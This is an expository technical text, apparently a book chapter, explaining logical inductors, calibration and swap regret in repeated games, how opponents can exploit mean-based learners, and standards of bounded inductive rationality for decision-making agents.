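A reasoner would have to be logically omniscient to be coherent about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues relax this requirement by limiting the bettors' computing time and letting the reasoner's prices improve as proofs come in.

Logical induction deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Someone who has read a computer program's code may be unsure of its output because it depends on a coin toss she didn't see, in which case she has to find out how the coin landed. She may also be unsure because she hasn't worked out what the program does. This is logical uncertainty, and she can resolve it by thinking, without any new information.

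In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start with a logically omniscient reasoner, who gives probability 1 to every true statement about the whole numbers and 0 to every false one. No program can calculate her probabilities. A formula of arithmetic can define anything a program calculates, and a formula that defined her probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, as whatever has probability 1. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula does that. The most natural weaker demand concerns only what is provable. A formula can define probabilities that meet this demand, but a program still can't calculate them.

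A reasoner who relies on proofs alone has no opinion about a statement until she finds a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this drawback for FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that the other will cooperate. When the search fails, FairBot treats an opponent that is very likely to cooperate the same as one that is very unlikely to. A price for the sentence "the opponent cooperates" would distinguish them.

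### The market and its traders

In the game of Garrabrant and colleagues, a share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false. Every day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and anyone can buy or sell at that price. A deductive process produces a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

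A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy gives a formula for the number of shares to buy of each sentence it trades, which may depend on all prices up to and including today's. The formula must be continuous in the prices, and the program's running time on day *n* must be polynomial in *n*. For example, a trader can compare the price of any sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in proportion to the difference.

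Some shares will never pay out, because the theory proves neither the sentence nor its negation. The definition of exploitation therefore uses the value of a trader's holdings in plausible worlds. A plausible world on day *n* labels every sentence true or false, in a way that obeys the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved by then. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

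Suppose the market price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.5 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent 4.5, and in some plausible worlds its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader is 5 ahead on day 10 and gains another 0.5 each day after that. It therefore exploits the market while risking only 4.5.

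A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it pays 5 for ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least 10 in every plausible world, even if the theory proves neither φ nor ψ.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and its prices form a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader can win any finite amount without violating the criterion. But the criterion is stricter than Ville's test in another way, because winnings count in any world that the proofs have not ruled out, even if the trader could never collect them.

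### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor from three programs, which they call the budgeter, the trading firm and the market maker.

The budgeter keeps a trader's losses within a budget *b* in every plausible world. Suppose the budget is 5, the trader's holdings are worth −3 in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another 4 there. Only 2 of the budget is left in that world, so the budgeter halves the order. If the holdings have already fallen to −5 in a plausible world, the budgeter cancels all further orders. It doesn't change the orders of a trader whose holdings would never have fallen to −5.

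The trading firm combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. To list them, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and cancels the day's trade whenever a program exceeds its limit. The trader in position *k* on the list joins on day *k*, in separate copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The firm multiplies the orders of the copy with budget *b* by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. That copy can lose at most *b*, so the firm as a whole can lose at most

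Σ *b* 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ = 2, summed over all *k* and *b*.

If some trader exploits the market, one of its copies has a budget large enough that it never restricts the copy's trades. That copy's winnings are unbounded even when multiplied by its small weight, and the other copies lose at most 2 in total, so the firm also exploits the market.

Before setting the day's prices, the market maker sees the firm's order as a function of those prices. It uses a function that adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This function is continuous and maps the cube of possible prices into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys shares in a sentence only if their price is 1 and sells them only if their price is 0, so it cannot profit in any world. With a single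 sentence, this is the rule Forecaster used against a continuous stake.

For example, suppose φ costs *p* and "not not φ" costs *q*. One trader buys 0.2 − *p* shares of φ, another buys 0.8 − *q* shares of "not not φ", and a third buys *q* − *p* shares of φ and sells the same number of "not not φ". Their orders balance at *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.6.

| Trader | Shares of φ | Shares of "not not φ" |
|---|---|---|
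| Values φ at 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Values "not not φ" at 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Trades on the difference | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The third trader pays 0.08 and receives 0.12 for shares that must end up worth the same, so it gains 0.04 from the other two. If this happens every day with a new pair of sentences, at least one of the other two runs low on its budget. The budgeter then cuts that trader's orders, and the two prices move closer together.

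A program may not be able to find the exact fixed point, but on day n it can try one list of rational prices after another until the firm's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. The firm's total gain then always stays below 1. If any polynomial-time trader exploited the market, that total would have no upper bound, so no such trader exploits it.

### What the traders enforce

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property.

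The price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high. The trader would make at least 0.2 on each swing and never own more than one share. It can wait for the swings, so it doesn't need to predict them. To make its orders continuous, it trades gradually as the price approaches each level.

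The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose φ and ψ cannot both be true, but the price of "φ or ψ" settles 0.1 below the sum of their prices. Once the deductive process has proved that they cannot both be true, a trader can buy "φ or ψ" and sell φ and ψ every day, gaining 0.1 a day whatever is true. Similar traders push the limiting price of every theorem to 1 and that of every refutable sentence to 0.

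If the theory neither proves nor refutes φ, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. A price tending to 0 would attract a trader that buys one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, and so on. The trader would spend at most 1 in total but accumulate an unlimited number of shares, and φ remains true in some plausible world. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the price of that sentence in a market over Peano arithmetic does not tend to 1. Yet for any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the day-*n* price of "no proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols leads to a contradiction" does tend to 1.

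### Ahead of the proofs

Coherence in the limit is fairly easy to achieve on its own. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 until she saw a proof and then raise it to 1, which would at least get all the theorems right eventually. A logical inductor also has to recognize patterns before proofs are found.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes so long on input *n* that the deductive process can confirm this only long after day *n*. Let φₙ be the sentence "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2". This sentence is easy to write down, so a trader can buy a share of φₙ whenever its price on day *n* is below 0.99, wait for the proof, and start again. Since every φₙ is a theorem, the trader gains at least 0.01 each time and holds at most one share at a time. The day-*n* price of φₙ must therefore tend to 1, however long the proofs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to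 the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

On day *n*, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must add up to nearly 1, even if they don't yet indicate which output is correct. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all three and waiting for the answer.

When traders can find no pattern in a sequence of sentences, the prices converge to the frequency of true ones. Let φₙ be the sentence "the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7", and suppose that about a tenth of these sentences are true in every subsequence a trader could select. This is von Mises's requirement for a collective, with his selection rules replaced by efficient ones that may depend continuously on the market's prices. The price of φₙ on day *n* then tends to 0.1. If it kept falling below 0.09, a trader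 could profit by buying on those days, because about one share in ten would pay 1. No one has proved that the digits of π have this property.

### Calibration when answers come late

The calibration theorem concerns sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down quickly and that the theory either proves or refutes. Take the days on which the price of φₙ lies between *a* and *b*, and suppose there are infinitely many. If the frequency of true sentences on those days converges, its limit lies between *a* and *b*. If it doesn't converge, it still comes back again and again to values as close as we like to that range. (In the exact statement, days with prices near *a* or *b* count only partly, to keep the condition continuous.)

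To see why, suppose the frequency eventually stayed above *b* by a fixed margin. A trader could spread a small budget evenly over a long run of those days, wait until the deductive process had settled every sentence in the run, and then begin a longer run. If each run is much longer than everything before it, the frequency within each run is also above *b*, and the trader profits on every run.

This guarantee is weaker than Foster and Vohra's, whose forecaster becomes calibrated on every sequence of weather. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a very distant digit of π is even, and false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 0.5. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences up to that point are true, and if the next 10,000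 are false, at most 10% of the sentences are true by the end of that cluster. Her prices can look badly calibrated at almost any moment, even though she has made no avoidable mistake.

The weather forecaster avoids this because she learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. She could start to correct her error after one wet day in such a cluster, but the market may not get the answer about the digit until the whole cluster has passed. A further theorem confirms that the delay causes the problem. If a fast program can settle each sentence in a subsequence before the market has to price the next one, the average difference between price and truth on that subsequence tends to 0.

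### Prices for the market's own prices

A program sets the prices, so arithmetic can express sentences about them. Today's prices for such sentences give an expected value for the price of φ on a later day *m*. To within about a hundredth, this expected value is the average of today's prices for the hundred sentences "the price of φ on day *m* will be above 0", "above 0.01" and so on up to "above 0.99".

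Today's price for φ must be close to this expected later price. Suppose φ costs 0.3 today and its expected price on day *m* is 0.5. A trader buys one share of φ for 0.3 and sells a hundredth of a share in each of the hundred sentences, for a total of 0.5. On day *m* the trader sells φ, and the proceeds cover what it owes on the hundred sentences to within 0.01. It keeps about 0.2 whatever the price of φ is that day. As in the other results, the theorem concerns a sequence of sentences like φ, and the gap between today's price and the expected later price tends to 0 along the sequence.

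Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of self-trust. Today's price for φ, conditional on its price on some later day being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if φ looks unlikely now.

Sentences that refer to their own prices could cause problems. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 0.8". It is true if the price is below 0.8 and false otherwise, like the weather chosen by the Reality that defeats every deterministic forecaster. Because orders vary continuously with price, a suitable price again exists. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price converges to 0.8 and ends up so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 0.8 it is on.

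### How long the improvement takes

The theorems are about what happens eventually. Changing all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first million days, would still leave a logical inductor. We therefore can't infer anything about the prices on any particular day from the fact that the criterion is met.

The construction limits how much a given trader can win. The trading firm's gain stays below 1 and the other copies lose at most 2, so the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. For the hundredth trader with a budget of 1, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰. The limit depends on the trader's position on the list and is far too high to be of practical use.

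No choice of list would give a computable limit on the waiting time. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that falls outside one of the margins after the day named for it. One search would always succeed, because a theorem has a proof and the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist.

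Computing each day's prices also takes an enormous amount of computation. The market maker tries lists of fractions by brute force, checking each list against every relevant combination of true and false. The traders run in polynomial time, but the market is not guaranteed to. Garrabrant and colleagues present their algorithm as a theoretical ideal and leave open whether a small version, with very fast traders and approximate prices, would work in practice. Dragonevskiy has since used limited bettors of roughly this kind to train language models.

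Users also cannot direct the algorithm's computation towards sentences related to a particular conjecture. They must wait while it works through all the traders.

### "For every number" and "for some number"

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which proposes a rival betting framework, objects that logical induction ignores the structure of sentences containing "some" and "every". The paper argues that, unlike probability theory, logical induction does not connect the price of "7 has property *P*" with the price of "some number has property *P*".

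That objection goes too far, because a theory containing the axioms of first-order logic proves that the sentence about 7 implies the sentence about some number, and the limiting prices respect every implication that the theory proves. The objection is right about a stronger link. We might want the price of "every number has property *P*" to approach 1 as the deductive process confirms *P* for 0, 1, 2 and so on without exception. Logical inductors do not guarantee this, and Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method could have this property together with coherence in the limit. Mercier and colleagues find the same obstacle when they require their reasoner's probabilities for "some number" to equal the limit of her probabilities for longer and longer lists of particular numbers. With that condition, her probabilities can't even be defined in arithmetic.

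### If the prices stopped moving

The limiting prices would fail the criterion if the market used them every day from the start. Suppose the language has symbols for the tosses of a coin, and the theory implies nothing about how they land. There are 2ᵐ possible results of the first *m* tosses, and their limiting prices add up to 1, so the cheapest costs at most 2⁻ᵐ. A trader works through the two results of one toss, then the four results of two tosses, and so on. Because prices never change, each day it sells yesterday's shares for what it paid and spends 1 on the next result.

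This trader never risks more than 1. When it reaches the cheapest result of *m* tosses, it owns at least 2ᵐ shares, and it is ahead by at least 2ᵐ − 1 in a world where the coin lands that way. Since *m* can be as large as we like, its plausible winnings have no upper bound. The strategy doesn't work against a real logical inductor, because the price can fall before the trader sells, and the trader may lose its stake repeatedly.

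This looks like a fault in the criterion, because it rejects the beliefs that a logical inductor approaches. If a program can generate the infinite sequence of tosses, the limiting price of its opening tosses stays above some positive number, however many tosses we include, so the trader's winnings are bounded. The trader can win without limit only in worlds that no program could describe. A weaker criterion could ignore those worlds and accept the constant prices.

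Defenders of the original criterion reply that it should apply to methods of setting prices, which should satisfy it for every deductive process. They rely on an unpublished result that any method satisfying a weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one. If that is correct, the choice between the two criteria matters only for prices designed for one particular process. The constant prices are an example. They may suit a process that publishes nothing about the coin, but if another process publishes the tosses one by one, the prices do not change, and a trader can buy shares in the published results for less than 1 every day. The construction of Garrabrant and colleagues already meets the defenders' stronger requirement, because it works with any deductive process.

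## Calibrated forecasts, regret and manipulation by an opponent

The forecasters and markets discussed so far only set prices. When someone acts on her forecasts, her payoffs depend on them, and if she is forecasting another player's moves, that player can choose them with her reaction in mind. Her regret is how much more she would have earned under some other rule of play. One version of regret links calibration to equilibrium in games and also determines whether an opponent can profit from the way she learns.

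### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Suppose a learner plays the same game many times against an opponent who has two moves, *y* = 1 and *y* = 0. Before each round, she forecasts the probability *p* that he will play 1. She then plays her best reply, the action with the highest expected payoff under that forecast.

Her swap regret is the most she could have gained by replacing each of her actions, wherever she took it, with one fixed alternative. If her forecasts are calibrated, her swap regret per round tends to zero. To see why, take the rounds in which she played some action *a*, and let *g*(*y*) be how much more an alternative *b* would have earned against the move *y*. Since *y* is 0 or 1, *g*(*y*) = *g*(0) + *dy*, where *d* = *g*(1) − *g*(0). Over those rounds,

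Σ *g*(*y*ₜ) = Σ (*g*(0) + *dp*ₜ) + *d* Σ (*y*ₜ − *p*ₜ).

The terms *g*(0) + *dp*ₜ are never positive, because she expected *a* to do at least as well as *b* whenever she chose it. The rest of the sum is the gain of a bettor who buys *d* tickets on the opponent's move each time her forecast leads her to play *a*. His bets depend only on her forecast, so calibration limits his winnings. If |*d*| never exceeds *D*, her swap regret is at most *D* times her calibration error. With payoffs between 0 and 1, *D* is at most 2, so a calibration error of 0.01 per round limits her swap regret to 0.02 per round.

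The argument only needs her forecasts to be right on average over all the rounds in which they lead to the same action, which is weaker than full calibration. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) use this condition in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* for opponents with many moves, where full calibration can take exponentially longer as the number of moves grows.

A forecaster who advises many agents without knowing their payoffs has a harder task. One of them might repeat her forecast and be penalized by its squared error. His best swap replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on the days she gave it, so his swap regret per day equals her calibration score from the Brier decomposition. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) uses such an agent to show that she must keep this score low if every agent is to have low swap regret.

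### External regret

External regret compares the learner's total payoff with what she would have received by playing the best single action in every round. It can be zero while her swap regret is large. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. Suppose play alternates between two pairs of moves.

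| Rounds | Her move | His move | Her payoff | Rock instead | Paper instead | Scissors instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Scissors | Paper | +1 | −1 | −6 | +1 |
| Even | Paper | Scissors | −1 | +1 | −1 | −6 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0 | −3.5 | −2.5 |

No single move would have earned the player more than 0 on average, so she has no external regret. But her opponent plays scissors every time she plays paper. Replacing paper with rock would turn each of those losses into a win, so her swap regret is 1 per round. Low swap regret implies low external regret, because replacing every move with the same one, such as rock, is itself a swap.

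Multiplicative weights is one of several simple methods that achieve low external regret. It gives each action a weight and, after each round, multiplies that weight by a factor that increases with the payoff the action would have earned. The learner plays each action with a probability proportional to its weight, so her play shifts towards successful actions much as Skeptic's money shifts towards his successful accounts. With *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, her expected external regret after *n* rounds is at most 2√((ln *k*)/*n*) per round, which is about 0.021 for three actions and 10,000 rounds.

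If agents want only low external regret, a forecaster can serve all of them without being calibrated. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) construct a randomized forecaster that, for yes-or-no events, keeps every such agent's total external regret to order √*T* over *T* rounds. No forecaster can guarantee an ordinary calibration error that low.

### Correlated equilibrium

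A mediator draws a pair of moves from a distribution that both players know, and tells each player only her own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. In a repeated game, the record of past rounds can replace this distribution. The mediator then draws a past round at random and tells each player the move she made in it. Neither player can gain by disobeying exactly when neither has swap regret.

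*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) proves that if every player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' moves and plays a best reply to those forecasts, the frequencies of the combinations of moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. The players don't need to communicate or know each other's payoffs. Each player can keep her forecasts calibrated by randomizing them, whatever the others do.

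Each player must also break ties in a fixed way. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, so heads and tails are equally good replies. If both play tails in odd rounds and heads in even rounds, their forecasts are calibrated, but the player who needs the coins to differ loses every round. Her choice depends on the round number, so the bettor who matches her swap needs to know more than the forecast.

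In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomize independently, and each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Calibration alone does not lead players to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Vohra show that in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium can be reached with some calibrated forecasts. A correlated equilibrium can be better for both players. In Hartline's game, the only Nash equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and each player then loses an average of 2 per round because of the ties. In one correlated equilibrium, the six untied pairs occur equally often and both players average 0. A player told to play paper then knows that the other is equally likely to play rock or scissors, so she expects 0 from paper, −2.5 from rock and −3.5 from scissors.

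Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Linear programming finds them efficiently, but computer scientists believe that no efficient method finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game.

### Profiting from a slow change of mind

An opponent can exploit a learner even when the learner has low external regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show this in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* with the following game. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's. The payoff of 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

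| Opponent's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. For simplicity, suppose the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. Multiplicative weights does this with high probability once one action is clearly ahead, so its result in a long game is nearly the same.

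| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | What she plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | |

While he plays Top, she learns to play Left. When he switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead after 50 rounds and she moves to Right. Middle is now her best reply, but it did so badly in the first half that it needs the entire second half to catch up. He earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in total.

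She ends with 0, and no single action would have earned more, so her external regret is zero. But he played Bottom whenever she played Right, and Middle would have earned her 1 in each of those rounds, so her swap regret is 450.

He could not have done this with a fixed strategy once she had learned her best reply to it. If he plays Top less than half the time, her best reply is Middle, and he loses 2 per round. If he plays Top between half and about 91% of the time, she plays Right and he averages at most 0. If he plays it more often than that, she plays Left and he gets 0. A player's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the most he can earn by committing to one mixed strategy when the other player plays a best reply to it. Here it is 0, while the manipulation earns him 0.9 per round.

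The same plan works against every method that seldom plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another action's. These methods, which Deng and colleagues call mean-based, include most of the popular ones. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues showing that a seller can extract the full surplus of a mean-based buyer.

In some games, low external regret is enough to protect the learner from manipulation. If the learner has only two actions, the gain from swapping them in every round is the gain from always playing one plus the gain from always playing the other, so low external regret implies low swap regret. If the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, the opponent can gain only what the learner loses, and the learner's low external regret limits that loss.

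### Learners without swap regret

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret per round tends to zero, the opponent's average payoff cannot stay above his Stackelberg value *V*. For each of her actions *b*, let β(*b*) be the fraction of rounds in which she played *b*, and let α(*b*) be the mixture of moves he used in those rounds. If she has no swap regret, *b* is a best reply to α(*b*), so his average payoff in those rounds is no more than he could get by committing to α(*b*), which is at most *V*. His overall average payoff is the average of these payoffs weighted by β(*b*), so it is also at most *V*.

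Haghtalab and colleagues derive the same limit directly from calibrated forecasts and best replies. They also show that an opponent who doesn't know her payoffs can learn to earn *V* on average, so *V* is the most he can earn on average in the long run.

To get rid of swap regret, the learner has to keep a separate record for each action. In the example, the record for Right is empty when she switches to Right, and Middle leads in it after one round of Bottom. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour turned this idea into a general method that runs one copy of multiplicative weights for each action. Each round, the learner finds probabilities *x*(*a*) such that if she picks the copy for action *a* with probability *x*(*a*) and then draws an action from that copy's probabilities, she again plays each action *a* with probability *x*(*a*). She credits the copy for *a* with a share *x*(*a*) of the round's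 payoffs. Because that copy has low external regret, no fixed replacement for *a* would have done much better. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a refined version keeps her swap regret to at most 2√((*k* ln *k*)/*n*) per round.

She needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. For any method with high swap regret on some sequence of payoffs, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) constructs a game in which an opponent can exploit it. By replaying that sequence, he in effect earns an amount proportional to her swap regret, which is what she would have gained from the best swap. Against a best reply, he could never earn more than 0.

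It may be a very long time before the protection takes effect. Hartline gives this game, again with the opponent's payoff first and 0.001 as the small number.

| Opponent's move | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, 0.001 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

His Stackelberg value is 0, because she prefers Right if there is any chance of Up. But if she plays Left against Up, she loses only 0.001 and he gains 1. If her swap regret is *r* per round, he can therefore gain up to 1,000*r* per round. If she uses the refined method tuned to payoffs between 0 and 1, it guarantees that his gain is below 0.1 per round only after about 550 million rounds. She loses very little in the meantime, so the delay matters mainly if she cares about what he gains.

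Whether a learner should want this protection from manipulation depends on the opponent. In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) study a learner who must choose a method before she knows the opponent's payoffs. They prove that if she chooses a no-swap-regret method, no other method would do at least as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against at least one. Multiplicative weights fails this standard in some games. But many other methods meet it, and in some contract problems both sides earn more if the learner uses a method that the opponent can manipulate.

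Two players who both use no-swap-regret algorithms may also have reason to stop. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), either player can secure her own Stackelberg value by abandoning her algorithm while the other continues. Their use of these algorithms is therefore stable only if both already earn close to their Stackelberg values.

### Private information and sequences of moves

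The theorem covers games in which each player makes one move per round and has no private information. In a Bayesian game, such as an auction, players have private information. In an extensive-form game, such as poker, they make several moves in sequence. In both kinds of game, it is unclear what counts as a swap. Suppose a bidder bids high half the time, whether an item is worth little or a lot to her. She may be mixing "always high" with "always low", or mixing "high only when it is worth a lot" with "high only when it is worth little". Both mixtures give the same bidding frequencies, but swapping one plan for another can have different effects in each.

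In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) resolve the ambiguity by using the description of the whole record that gives the learner the least regret. They call the result profile swap regret and prove that an opponent cannot manipulate a method if and only if the method keeps this regret low. Computing the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, but they construct a polynomial-time method that keeps this regret to order √*T* over *T* rounds.

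### Several learners at once

An opponent may face several learners at once, as the owner of an online marketplace does when its sellers all use pricing algorithms. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls the learners jointly non-manipulable if the opponent can't do better in the long run by adapting his play than by committing to one mixed strategy. It shows that learners can be jointly manipulable even if none of them has swap regret.

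In their example, two learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 for matching the opponent's move. The opponent earns 1 if the two learners' moves differ. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method on the same record, so they arrive at the same probability *p* of playing 1, but they draw their moves independently. Their moves differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 1/2.

If he alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the record stays balanced, *p* stays near 1/2, and after *T* rounds his average payoff is within 1/(8*T*) of 1/2. If he tosses a fair coin for each move, the record drifts from balance by chance, and both learners then lean the same way and agree more often. A biased coin has the same effect. His average payoff from any fixed strategy therefore stays below 1/2 by an amount that does not shrink as the game gets longer.

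Collina and colleagues prove a difference of only about 0.00001 per round, and the learners lose nothing by it, since each matches the opponent about half the time whether he alternates or tosses a fair coin. Another reason Collina and colleagues value non-manipulability is that an opponent with no incentive to keep changing his play is easier to deal with.

The proof for one learner does not work for two because the opponent's payoff depends on both learners' actions. Each learner's action is a best reply on average over the rounds in which she played it, but it may not be over the subset of those rounds in which the other learner played a particular action.

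Collina and colleagues give a set of methods that are jointly non-manipulable and leave no learner with swap regret. ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of the algorithm. Each round, the learners must compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, which may take too long in practice.

They then show that this difficulty is unavoidable. The learners play an arbitrary two-player game whose payoffs don't depend on what the opponent does. The opponent sees their current probabilities, but not their draws, before he moves. One of his moves always pays 0. Each of the others corresponds to a learner and an action, and pays him what that learner would gain by switching to that action. If the learners' probabilities are not a Nash equilibrium, one of these moves has a positive expected payoff. But if the learners have no external regret, no fixed strategy earns him more than 0 in the long run.

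Jointly non-manipulable learners must keep the opponent's average payoff close to 0, even when he adapts. If that average is at most ε, the learners' probabilities in a randomly chosen round form a Nash equilibrium to within 2ε with probability at least 1/2. Fast learning methods that achieved this in every game would therefore give a fast randomized way to find approximate Nash equilibria.

No polynomial-time methods can guarantee both joint non-manipulability and low external regret in every game unless PPAD is contained in FBPP. PPAD is a class of search problems, and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them. FBPP contains the search problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that FBPP contains all of PPAD.

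Learners who share private random draws can avoid the problem by acting as a single learner. But competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict the information they may exchange.

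## Boundedly rational inductive agents

A learner can measure her regret only if she knows what her other actions would have earned, but many decision-makers see only the payoff of the action they took. They could use a market of traders, such as a logical inductor, to estimate the other payoffs, but nobody can settle a bet on the payoff of an action that wasn't taken.

### Bets that nobody settles

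*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 each day and receives that amount. The agent gets the expected payoff of each choice from a logical inductor and makes the choice with the higher one. Traders set these expectations through conditional bets. If the agent takes 5, all bets on what happens when it takes 10 are cancelled, and the traders get their stakes back.

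Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It prices the payoff of taking 5 correctly and uses the rest of its wealth to push the expected payoff of taking 10 below 5, so the agent takes 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about 5 are accurate and its bets about 10 are called off when the agent doesn't take 10. It can do the same the next day, and no other trader has enough money to correct the price. The agent can therefore take 5 forever, even though its beliefs meet the logical induction criterion.

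One remedy is to make the agent try each action with a small probability ε. The trader then loses money whenever the agent tries 10, and the agent learns to take 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. But some actions are too dangerous to try even occasionally. Garrabrant worries more that an action tried at random can have different consequences from the same action taken on purpose.

For example, suppose an agent takes either 5 or 10 each day, and receives that number plus 100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking 5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so it can't tell on which days the agent will experiment. An agent that nearly always takes 5 earns about 105 a day. On the rare days when it tries 10, the prediction stays the same and it earns about 110, so it learns to prefer 10. The predictor then learns to expect 10, and the agent ends up with about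 10 a day.

### An offer that defeats omniscience

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard of rationality for agents that face a sequence of decisions and learn only the reward of the option they chose. It illustrates the need for this standard with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a choice between two options. Option A pays 1/2 for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this decision, chooses A, and 0 otherwise.

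Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows every logical fact and maximizes expected utility. It then knows what its program will choose. If the program will choose A, the agent knows that B yields 1, so it must choose B. If the program will choose B, the agent knows that B yields 0, so it must choose A. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist. Reality defeats every deterministic forecaster in the same way, by making the outcome depend on the forecast.

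A deterministic agent can't avoid regret here either. If it takes B in a fraction *q* of the rounds, it earns (1 − *q*)/2 per round. If B's payoffs had stayed the same, it would have earned 1/2 per round by always taking A and 1 − *q* by always taking B. Its regret is therefore at least 1/4 per round for every *q*.

### Promises and tests

In Oesterheld and colleagues' standard, the agent chooses an option each round and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis likewise consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each round. The class of strategies is now a set of hypotheses, such as all programs of up to eight megabytes or all programs that run within a given time limit.

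The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent estimates. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to do what it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over its tests. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate on average: the sum of its estimates minus its rewards over the first *T* rounds, divided by *T*, eventually stays below any given positive number.
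- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record in those rounds falls without limit.

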